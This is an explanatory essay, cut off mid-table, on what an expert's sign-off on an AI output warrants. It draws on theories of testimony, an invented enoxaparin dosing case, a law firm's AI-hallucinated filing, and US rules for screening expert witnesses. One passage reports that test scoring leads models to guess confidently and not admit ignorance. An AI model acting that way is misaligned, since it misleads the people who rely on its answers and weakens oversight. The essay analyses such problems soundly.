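# What expert review of individual AI outputs can warrant

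## What a sign-off is and which claims it may be taken to support

In expert review of AI outputs, a person trained in the relevant field reads what an AI system has produced before, or soon after, anyone uses it. The *output* may be an answer to a question, a document, a decision or a mathematical proof. A *sign-off* is a record that a named expert has reviewed one output and approved it. The *reviewer* is the expert who gives or refuses the sign-off.

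Other people then rely on the sign-off. A nurse gives the drug, a client signs the contract, or an editor prints the article, most of them without ever speaking to the reviewer. They need to know which statements the sign-off *warrants*, meaning which ones it gives them good reason to believe. It can strongly support one statement but barely support another that sounds similar.

Organisations also make *oversight claims*, which are general public or contractual statements that people review an AI system's outputs. The wording of these claims can cover very different practices. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, for instance, distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which a member of staff reviews an output and decides whether and how to use it, from "human-on-the-loop" arrangements, in which the system acts first and staff look at some of its actions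 afterwards. "Our clinicians oversee the AI" would be a fair description of either. Some statements concern testing before release. OpenAI described the models behind its ChatGPT for Healthcare product as "evaluated through physician-led testing", according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). That phrase means that doctors took part in testing the models, but it doesn't specify whether a doctor will read any particular answer the hospital receives.

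### Why there is something to review

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text to produce similar text. They seldom misspell a word, and their characteristic error is a false statement in good prose, known in the field as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training.

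In the first stage, pretraining, the model fits the statistical patterns in its text. It can learn spelling this way, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the analysis predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthday facts after this stage, even if all the training text was true. The general argument relates producing text to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that sorts badly cannot produce only valid statements, and under the paper's assumptions its error rate in producing text is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting.

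Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

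Errors in technical answers can be harder to see because the working looks sound. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free AI tools about antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys (*User Beware*, 2026). For a 10 kg child on a blood-filtering machine, one tool correctly converted the machine's flow rate to the child's body size and applied standard equations from a published study. It then recommended 320–400 mg a day without showing how it got there, although the literature supported 800–1,200 mg. It also misstated its own dose per kilogram per hour by a factor of ten. Developers have since replaced those versions, but reviewers still have to be ready for answers in which most of the steps are right and the final number is wrong.

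Neither tone nor visible working settles whether an AI output is correct, so it has to be checked against something outside it, and that job usually goes to a person. In medicine, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. One US test for exempting clinical software from regulation as a medical device is whether the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In research, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the medical journal editors' committee ICMJE, makes humans responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy, because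 AI can produce "authoritative-sounding output" that is wrong. Lawyers who draft with AI are in a similar position when they sign a filing.

People also judge a model's answers during its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, they compare answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of that kind. Such a preference is much weaker than a sign-off, because the person only has to find one answer better than another.

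One reason to have a reviewer is to catch errors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. A sign-off may therefore serve as evidence about the output, an acceptance of responsibility for it, or both.

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. On some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone now outperform doctors who have access to the same systems, a result that prompted the title question of *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Human review therefore does not always improve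 the output, and what a reviewer's approval adds depends on what the reviewer did.

### An invented example: the pharmacist's approval

The following case is invented, though the dosing rules in it are real.

A 78-year-old man with poor kidney function is in hospital with a clot in a deep vein of his leg. The ward doctor wants to treat him with enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner that stays in the body longer when the kidneys are weak. At five in the afternoon, the doctor types the patient's age, sex, weight (70 kg), diagnosis and latest blood creatinine (2.5 mg per decilitre) into the hospital's AI system. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. The doctor asks what treatment dose the product information recommends for him.

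The output is a short paragraph. It gives the patient's creatinine clearance, a standard measure of how well the kidneys filter, as 24 mL per minute. It explains that at that level, 1 mg per kilogram should be given once a day instead of the usual twice, recommends 70 mg injected under the skin once a day, and cites the product information.

A hospital pharmacist reviews it. She sees the doctor's question and the output on one screen, and she reads the output before working anything out for herself. She then makes three checks. She recalculates the clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which for a man is

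(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (62 × 70) ÷ (72 × 2.5) ≈ 24 mL/min.

She opens the product information herself on emc, a British website that publishes such documents. The entry is titled *Inhixa 2,000 IU (20 mg) in 0.2 mL solution for injection*, and Inhixa is a brand of enoxaparin. To treat a clot of this kind in a patient with a clearance between 15 and 30 mL per minute, the entry lists a dose of 1 mg per kilogram once daily. Finally, she multiplies 1 mg by 70. Everything agrees with the output. After four minutes she enters "Approved", and the system adds her name and the time.

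She does not open the patient's chart, so she does not check whether his weight was measured or estimated, or whether his creatinine has been steady over the past few days. She also does not look at his platelet count, his other medicines, any earlier reaction to heparin (the drug family that includes enoxaparin), or the procedures the ward has planned for him. She asks the AI system the question only once and looks at none of its answers about other patients.

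The weight is right and the creatinine has been steady for weeks, so 70 mg once a day is the recommended dose in the product information. The doctor who typed the question did not mention that the chart also lists a lumbar puncture for nine o'clock the next morning. In this procedure, a doctor passes a needle into the lower spine to draw off fluid.

The *scope* of a sign-off is the set of parts and properties of the output that the reviewer checked. Here it consists of the clearance estimate (taking the typed values as given), the dosing rule and the multiplication. A reader can't tell this from the word "Approved". Liu and colleagues propose a fuller record for knowledge that people draw out of AI systems, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the scope and limitations, and who validated it and when. Their example entry, about database software, records that one engineer validated the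 claim for web services and that this validation does not extend to batch processing.

### Five claims that readers run together

A nurse who sees "Approved" on the screen that evening might take it to support any of the following:

1. A review took place.
2. The reviewer found no error of the kinds she looked for.
3. The answer is correct.
4. It is safe to act on the answer in this case.
5. The system gives such answers reliably.

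The claims run from weakest to strongest in that each generally takes more evidence to establish than the one before. But a stronger claim does not necessarily imply a weaker one, or the reverse, since a reliable system can still give a wrong answer and a wrong answer is sometimes harmless to follow. The risk for someone relying on a sign-off lies in moving from a claim that the record supports to a stronger one that it may not support.

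A reviewer may find an error that the sign-off does not show. Suppose the AI had recommended 70 mg twice a day, and the pharmacist had noticed the error and written a comment, but the hospital's software showed the ward only the status "reviewed by pharmacist". The status would be accurate, but a nurse who read it as "no error found" would give a double dose. A similar problem arises when a reviewer has doubts but no authority to reject the output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who hold that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Claim 1 can be true even if the clinician has none of these.

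Claim 2, that the reviewer found no error of the kinds she looked for, is also true if she looked for nothing, but it is then worthless. Its value depends entirely on the scope of her review, so a reader who does not know the scope cannot judge how much the claim supports.

Next, the reviewer may find no error although the answer is wrong. Change one fact in the example, so that the patient's creatinine had doubled since the day before. Equations such as Cockcroft–Gault are of limited reliability when kidney function is changing fast, as Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026) note in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*. The patient's true clearance might then be below 15 mL per minute, a level at which the product information does not recommend enoxaparin for treating a clot at all. Each of the pharmacist's three checks would still have come out as it did. She would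 have found no error, quite honestly, in an answer that was wrong about this patient. (How often expert reviewers miss errors is a matter for measurement, and an example cannot settle it.)

Sometimes the correct answer is itself unclear. Dworakowska and colleagues describe a 93 kg woman whose creatinine clearance is 77 mL per minute when calculated with her actual weight and 55 when calculated with a weight adjusted for obesity. She takes 40 mg a day of olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug whose product information caps the dose at 20 mg for clearances from 20 to 60. Her dose is therefore acceptable if her clearance is 77 but twice the limit if it is 55, and no method of choosing the weight has been validated for every patient. A reviewer who repeated an AI system's calculation with the same weight would confirm the arithmetic but would not settle the harder question of which weight to use.

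In the original example, where the patient's kidneys are steady and the lumbar puncture is in the chart, the answer is correct but unsafe to act on. At treatment doses, the product information requires at least 24 hours between the last injection and a needle in the spine, and it advises doctors to consider at least 48 for a patient with this clearance. An injection at six in the evening would leave fifteen hours before the puncture. The danger is bleeding around the spinal cord, which can cause "long-term or permanent paralysis", according to the US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection*. The pharmacist confirmed the output's answer to the doctor's question, but nobody had asked whether the patient should have the injection that evening.

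The line between claims 3 and 4 depends partly on how the question is worded. If the doctor had asked "What should I give this patient this evening, considering everything in his chart?", leaving out the puncture would have made the answer wrong, because nobody should give that dose tonight. But people usually ask AI systems narrower questions, and reviewers usually check the answer against the question as asked, so it is worth keeping the two claims apart.

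In a final version of the case, there is no lumbar puncture, the dose is right, the nurse gives it, and the patient does well. The same evening, a doctor on another ward enters identical values for another patient, and the system recommends 70 mg twice a day. Hambrick and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency when each investigator put the same questions to one AI tool three times, in a fresh browser session each time. Measured against the lowest dose given, the recommended daily dose varied on average by 50% for the most consistent tool and 469% for the least consistent. Their questions were much harder than looking up a dose of enoxaparin, so the figures do not carry over to the pharmacist's case, but they show that one answer can be a poor guide to the next. The pharmacist's sign-off covers only one output, so it remains accurate whatever the system recommends for the other patient.

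Readers are more prone to this last confusion with oversight claims than with single sign-offs, because oversight claims are already about the system. If the hospital announced that a pharmacist reviews every AI dosing answer, it would be asserting claim 1 about each answer. A patient could easily take the announcement to mean claim 5, but it could be true even if the pharmacists were rejecting a third of the answers they reviewed.

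## Whether a sign-off gives evidence or accepts responsibility

When the nurse in the pharmacist's case reads "Approved" and draws up the injection, he takes the word of someone he may never have met. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which for them means anything one person tells another. They disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker, and about whether a speaker's word serves as evidence or as a kind of guarantee. The value of a sign-off depends a good deal on the second question.

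### Why anyone may believe what they are told

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that our trust in testimony comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and from finding that facts usually match reports (quoted in Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*). Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. These reasons must not themselves rest on testimony, and the listener must have no unanswered reason for doubt. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that a listener may believe testimony by default, unless something counts against it, because people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe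 what they hear, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

The usual objection to Hume is that hardly anybody has done the checking. To find out whether people generally speak the truth, you might test Alice's reports against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, but the checks would either be circular or never end. A reductionist can instead ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Reid's critics object that his view allows gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but also no reason to believe it, and would be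 foolish to do so.

Hume's and Reid's views differ less on sign-offs than they seem to. The nurse has positive reasons to trust the approval, since the hospital hired the pharmacist, the state licensed her, and approved doses have rarely harmed his patients. A follower of Hume would point out that these reasons support the belief that pharmacists know about drugs and that doses on this ward are usually right, but are weak evidence about how often this pharmacist notices when the AI system is wrong. A follower of Reid would let the nurse trust the approval until he learned something that undermined that trust, such as that reviewers often approve wrong answers.

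Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. You may well be justified in believing the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman argues that facts about the speaker can matter a great deal whichever general theory of testimony is correct. For a reviewer, the most important fact is whether she looked at the output.

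### Evidence or guarantee

The evidential view treats a statement as a fact to reason from, like a thermometer reading. When a nurse infers that a dose is right because the pharmacist approved it, the inference is as reliable as the pharmacist.

The assurance view starts from what people do when they tell each other things. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something thereby openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a reason for belief that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that a speaker can give a listener a reason to believe either by influencing his evidence, which leaves him responsible for what he makes of it, or by inviting his trust, which makes her partly responsible. If she tells him it is noon and he has no doubts about her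 watch, he slights her by acting as if he had been given no reason to think so. If he only overhears her telling somebody else, he need not be slighting anyone by acting that way. Because she invited his trust, he can demand her reasons if someone challenges the belief, and can criticise her for misleading him if she has none.

One argument against treating such a guarantee as evidence is that an assurance counts only because the speaker meant to give it, whereas a fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it. Moran objects to the evidential view on similar grounds. We normally trust a cigarette butt in an ashtray less once we learn that someone left it there to make us believe something. All speech is deliberate in this way, so if it were merely evidence, we ought to be suspicious of all of it. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical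 Reviews answers that it depends on why someone produced the evidence, because people also produce evidence for our benefit. That seems right for sign-offs. A pharmacist who writes down her calculation so that others can follow it produces evidence deliberately, and this doesn't make it less trustworthy. The evidential view has more trouble explaining why a nurse can reproach the pharmacist for a mistake but not a thermometer for a wrong reading. An account that treats her purely as an instrument leaves out what she owes him.

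The best-known objection to the assurance view concerns eavesdroppers. In another of Lackey's cases, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn listens in unnoticed. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges speakers just as well. Your friend has not assured her of anything, yet she seems to have as good a reason as you to believe the claim. So the assurance appears to add nothing to the grounds for belief.

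According to the review, Moran answers that Evelyn has the same reason to believe the speaker as you do. She knows that the speaker has given someone a right to complain, and people tend not to do that without good grounds. In the same way, every driver can expect other drivers to keep roughly to the speed limit, although only the police can enforce it. Most readers of a sign-off are in Evelyn's position. The pharmacist may have had only the ward doctor in mind when she approved the dose, but the nurse, an auditor or the patient's daughter may read the sign-off later. With this answer, though, Moran concedes a lot to the evidential view. If a guarantee supports belief because people avoid exposing themselves to complaint, then its strength depends on how often wrong doses come to light, whether anyone would trace one back to the pharmacist, and what would happen to her if they did. Where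 errors seldom surface, she risks little by accepting responsibility, so her sign-off is poor evidence that she checked.

A reviewer can therefore accept responsibility for an output without giving much evidence that it is correct, or the reverse. Suppose the pharmacist is near the end of her shift with ninety outputs waiting, and she clicks "Approved" four seconds after the enoxaparin answer appears. Her name is on the record, so the hospital and the patient know whom to ask if the dose turns out to be wrong, but they know hardly more than before about whether it is wrong. Suppose instead that a colleague walks past, works out the dose from curiosity and says, "I get 70 as well, but I'm not checking this officially." She has supplied some evidence but declined responsibility, since, as Hinchman observes, speakers can phrase things so that the listener cannot hold them to account. The four-second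 click could satisfy a hospital that only needs a name for its records, but the colleague's calculation would be more useful to the nurse.

### What an approval passes on

Lackey argues that listeners can come to know something from a speaker who does not know it, and that believing a speaker who does know it is not always enough to give them knowledge. In the first of two examples, Stella, a schoolteacher with creationist convictions, teaches her class from good textbooks that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not know this, because she does not believe it, but her pupils can come to know it from what she says. In the second, Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells his friend Quinn, who is so infatuated with him that he would believe anything he said. Quinn believes him, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed it just as firmly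 in the face of massive evidence that Kevin was joking.

A reviewer can be like Stella. A pharmacist who privately distrusts every AI answer can still follow a sound checking procedure and record the result faithfully, so her readers can learn something that she does not believe herself. Readers can be like Quinn. If ward staff give whatever dose the screen shows as approved, however odd, they do not know that the dose is right, even on evenings when the pharmacist does. A one-word approval also conveys less than she knows, because it leaves out the scope of her review.

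Two cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, closely resemble ordinary review work. In both, Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and she believes him when he says that Barney spent the day at a conference. In the first case, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma reasons the same way and reaches the same true belief in both cases, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first. If a careful pharmacist approves a correct answer one evening without reading it, the nurse is in the same position as Wilma in the second case, and nothing in the record would distinguish that evening from any other.

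Lackey herself holds that the speaker must in fact be reliable and that the listener must have at least some reason to think so, though less than Hume's followers usually require. Applied to a sign-off, this means that a sensible reader cannot make up for a careless reviewer, and that even a careful review is not entirely enough if the reader would have accepted anything.

### Judging the reviewer from outside

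Goldman asked how a layperson could judge which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and listed five kinds of evidence that might favour one of them: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A non-expert reading a sign-off usually has less evidence of the reviewer's reliability, because there is only one expert and she may have written only one word.

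Goldman doubts that laypeople can often assess an expert's argument directly, since many of its premises are *esoteric*, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. Laypeople can sometimes judge indirectly. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and is never rebutted in return, that is some evidence of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that quickness and polish are unreliable signs. An approval without reasons gives the nurse no argument from the pharmacist to judge in either way. The argument on the nurse's screen comes from the AI system, so its fluency doesn't show whether the pharmacist thought about it. The pharmacist's written working would help, because the nurse could at least repeat the multiplication and see that the pharmacist had opened the product information.

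**Agreement.** It may look as though the nurse has two sources who agree, the AI system and the pharmacist. Goldman shows when a second opinion of this kind adds nothing, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Write H for the claim that the answer is correct, A for the event that the system gives the answer, and R for the event that the reviewer approves it. The two events together support H to the extent that they are likelier if H is true than if it is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

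P(A and R | H) ÷ P(A and R | not H) = [P(A | H) ÷ P(A | not H)] × [P(R | A and H) ÷ P(R | A and not H)]

The bar means "given that". The left-hand factor on the right of the equation is the support from the system's answer alone, and the other is what the approval contributes. If the reviewer is just as likely to approve the answer when it is false as when it is true, her factor equals 1 and her approval changes nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. She need not approve everything. A reviewer who approves 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones is one too, and so is a reviewer who approves 40% of each. (The same test applies to agreement among several human experts.)

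To pass the test, a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system when it is wrong. Goldman describes two ways to do this. She can form her opinion independently of the other source, for instance by working out the dose before she reads the output. Or she can start from the other source's reasons, look for objections to them and agree only if the objections fail. The pharmacist's checks allowed her to disagree with the system when it used a wrong dosing rule or made an arithmetic error. They could not catch a wrong weight or a sudden rise in creatinine, so she was a non-discriminating reflector on those points, however conscientious she was.

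A pharmacist's licence records that other experts found her competent in the methods and basic facts of the field. It is good evidence that she knows how kidney function affects a dose. But it predates the output she is reviewing, and usually the AI system too, so it is much weaker evidence that she can spot a wrong number in a well-written paragraph, and no evidence that she had time to look for one. Courts also look beyond credentials when deciding whether to admit an expert witness.

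**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Reviewers of AI outputs also have interests. A reviewer who is paid per item gains from approving quickly, and if the software asks for a written explanation only when she rejects an answer, approval is also easier. Personal liability may instead lead her to reject answers that are fine. Goldman thinks a layperson can often find out about interests more easily than about other things. That is probably true when a lawyer can question a witness about fees in open court, but a nurse is unlikely to know how many outputs the pharmacist had to clear that day.

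Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence, because questions that are esoteric at one time can become easy later. Only specialists can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether they were right. Approvals are harder to score. A patient who receives half the proper dose may recover anyway, and one who is harmed may already have been very ill, so a wrong approval may never be discovered. A worse problem is that if the AI system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be too. Telling her apart from a careful colleague requires her *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects, and to calculate it someone has to know which outputs were wrong.

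### Whether the expert's word replaces other reasons

If the nurse has good grounds for treating the pharmacist as an authority on dosing, he still has to decide what to do with his own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for *preemption*, the view that an authority's word should replace the listener's other reasons on the question, not just add to them. The argument is that if the pharmacist has the better track record, the nurse will do worse on average when he lets his own opinion pull him away from hers. Defenders of the *total-evidence view* reply that an expert's word is a very strong reason, which the listener should weigh together with the rest. They give the example of a churchgoer whose otherwise reliable pastor tells him that women are inherently inferior to men. On the preemptive account, the churchgoer could apparently be justified in believing this, because his reasons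 for thinking otherwise would no longer count.

The disagreement matters in practice because the ward nurse may well know about the lumbar puncture. If the pharmacist's approval replaces his own reasons, he sets aside the one fact that should stop the injection. A defender of preemption can reply that the pharmacist was an authority on the dose but not on the timing, so her approval did not replace what the nurse knew. That reply is fair, but it helps only a nurse who knows the limits of the pharmacist's authority.

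Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the same question at an earlier step, when a person decides how far to defer to the system. Lange accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they can be more reliable than their users, but opposes letting their outputs replace the users' own reasons. A system's general success may lead people to assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. It also fails without the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a human expert's mistakes. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no grounds for her judgment.

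Under Lange's alternative, users defer to the system by default. They withhold or reconsider that deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange adds that few current systems easily qualify for this default.

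Deference has a further drawback for a reviewer, whether or not the system is worse than she is. A reviewer who lets the output replace her judgement becomes a *conduit*, an expert who passes on someone else's conclusion without forming an independent opinion. She approves the output whether it is right or wrong, so her approval is a non-discriminating reflection in Goldman's sense. If the system outperforms her at dosing, deferring to it may be her best way of having true beliefs about doses, but it also makes her sign-off worthless as additional evidence. Lange's rule reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the reviewer still defers whenever she finds no exception. What her approval adds will depend on how hard she looked for one.

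### Whether the AI system testifies too

Some philosophers would dispute the assumption so far that the output is something like an instrument reading and that only the pharmacist tells anybody anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists several authors who hold that chatbots make assertions. The traditional reply is that asserting something involves deciding to say it and either believing it or not, and it is far from obvious that language models decide or believe anything. Even if that is right, a model's sentence might still pass on information much as a person's does, if all that matters is whether some reliable process connects the sentence to the facts.

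Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people who deal with it can sanction it. They argue that models tuned for correctness may meet the first condition, but do not assert because nobody can sanction them in the relevant way. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take the case for chatbot assertion seriously but also find the objections weighty. People already argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and cite them, and *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) concludes that this default use has the functional marks of testimony, whether or not theory allows it to count as such.

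Reviewers can sign off on outputs before this dispute is settled, because the two sides disagree less about whether an output is evidence than about whether the system has the standing to testify. A thermometer's readings are useful even though a thermometer does not testify. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can in limited circumstances count as a credible expert, although it cannot count as a credible ordinary testifier. If that is right, the nurse may give the output as much weight as the system's record supports, but nobody has vouched for it until the pharmacist approves it.

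If the pharmacist is the only testifier, it matters a great deal what she has testified to. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate *proxy assertions*, statements that count as the human's own. "Approved" could mean that she has adopted the whole paragraph and answers for every sentence as if she had written it. It could also mean only that her three checks came out well, in which case no one has testified to the remaining sentences, though they appear under her name in the same confident prose. A nurse will tend to assume that she adopted everything, but a pharmacist facing a complaint will insist that she only reported the results of her checks.

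*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close the responsibility gap their statements create. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility. A reviewer who specifies which statements she stands behind would at least fill the gap for those statements. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, asks for more than this. Before a machine gives a flat yes or no on a high-stakes public matter, there should be a certificate that auditors can check and citizens can contest. They must be able to find the grounds for the answer, so a sign-off that gives only a name and a time would not qualify.

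### The lawyer's signature

United States litigation has a detailed rule on what a professional's signature means. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion filed for a client in a federal civil case. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer also certifies, on the same basis, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are marked as claims that further investigation will probably support, and that its denials have a reasonable basis.

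The lawyer thus certifies a belief and the work behind it. Opposing lawyers routinely sign papers that contradict each other, and both can comply with the rule, which they couldn't if a signature certified truth. The rule also assigns responsibility for a breach. A court may penalise the lawyer, but only as much as is needed to deter a repetition, and it must hold the firm jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances. An opponent seeking a penalty must first serve the request on the lawyer and allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

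A reviewer who signed on the same terms would be telling her readers, "I believe this answer is right, after a check that was reasonable for what was at stake." That is a stronger statement than "I found no error" but weaker than "this answer is correct". Readers must still guess what she considered reasonable, though in some cases they can guess safely. Confirming that a court decision exists takes a few minutes, so a lawyer's signature on a motion ought to be strong evidence that the decisions cited in it are real.

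Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* reports that the prestigious Wall Street firm filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations on 9 April 2026. The motion was part of the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy in New York, where lawyers' signatures are governed by Bankruptcy Rule 9011, which requires much the same certification as Rule 11. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm was seeking provisional and *ex parte* relief. *Ex parte* means that a party asks the court to act without first hearing the other side, so the judge relies especially heavily on the lawyers who signed.

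On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, and that some of these were AI hallucinations. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that the firm had policies and compulsory training on AI use, but its lawyers had not followed them, and a secondary review had also failed. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, many of the corrections fixed page references or descriptions of what a court had held, and others removed or replaced authorities that an AI tool seems to have invented.

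The system settled responsibility quickly. Within ten days a named partner had apologised to the court, telephoned his opponents to thank them, listed the errors and supplied a corrected motion. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found clerical slips but no further AI errors. But the signature had been very weak evidence on the point where it should have been strongest. The errors came to light because a reader with a strong incentive to find fault checked the motion, and few AI outputs get such a reader.

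One failure at one firm is not enough to estimate how often signed filings contain invented cases. Mukunda mentions a database of similar incidents that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small practices or people representing themselves. The database includes only failures that somebody caught. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of invented citations that nobody has noticed and the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI over the same period.

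## Checking that the reviewer is in a position to judge

Like the nurse, jurors often have to rely on experts in medicine or engineering whose reasoning they mostly cannot assess. In US courts, a judge therefore first decides whether each expert may give an opinion. A degree or a licence is not enough, so the judge also considers what the expert knew about the case and how they reached their opinion. A reader can ask similar questions about someone who reviews AI outputs.

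### How US courts screen experts

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify about an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the testimony because the test had not gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Some states, including New York, still apply this standard. It spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it keeps out sound methods while they are new and lets in an unsound one if a whole profession has adopted it.

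*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) was about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts, where judges must now decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable and relevant to the dispute. The Court suggested, but did not require, that they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it.

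*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the step from data to conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals he had handled at work, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice given huge doses developed tumours. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to hear the experts. It said a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's say-so. Someone who sees only the word "Approved" likewise has only the reviewer's word that the evidence supports the approval.

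Many experts rely more on experience than on published science. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a tyre had blown out on a minivan and a passenger had died. A tyre analyst inspected the tyre by eye and hand and concluded that it had been defective. The Supreme Court held that judges must screen experts like him too. Experience can be enough, but the expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that specialists in the field use in their ordinary work. The Court doubted that the analyst could reach his conclusion about this tyre, which was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, though it had no general objection to his method. He could not tell from his inspection whether the tyre had run for 10,000 miles or 50,000, yet he relied on the same inspection to rule out subtle signs of misuse.

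Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now collects these requirements. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that, more likely than not,

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury,
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

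The words "more likely than not" were added in December 2023. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, reported that many courts had been letting doubtful experts testify and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give them. Under an older official note to the rule, a witness who relies mainly on experience "must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion reached", why the experience is a sufficient basis for that conclusion, and how it applies to the facts.

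### The same questions for a reviewer

A hospital, a client or an auditor could put a version of each requirement to a reviewer.

| What the court asks about an expert | What to ask about a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Is the witness qualified on this question? | Does her expertise cover the question that this output answers? |
| Does the opinion rest on sufficient facts? | Did she see enough of the case, apart from what the output told her? |
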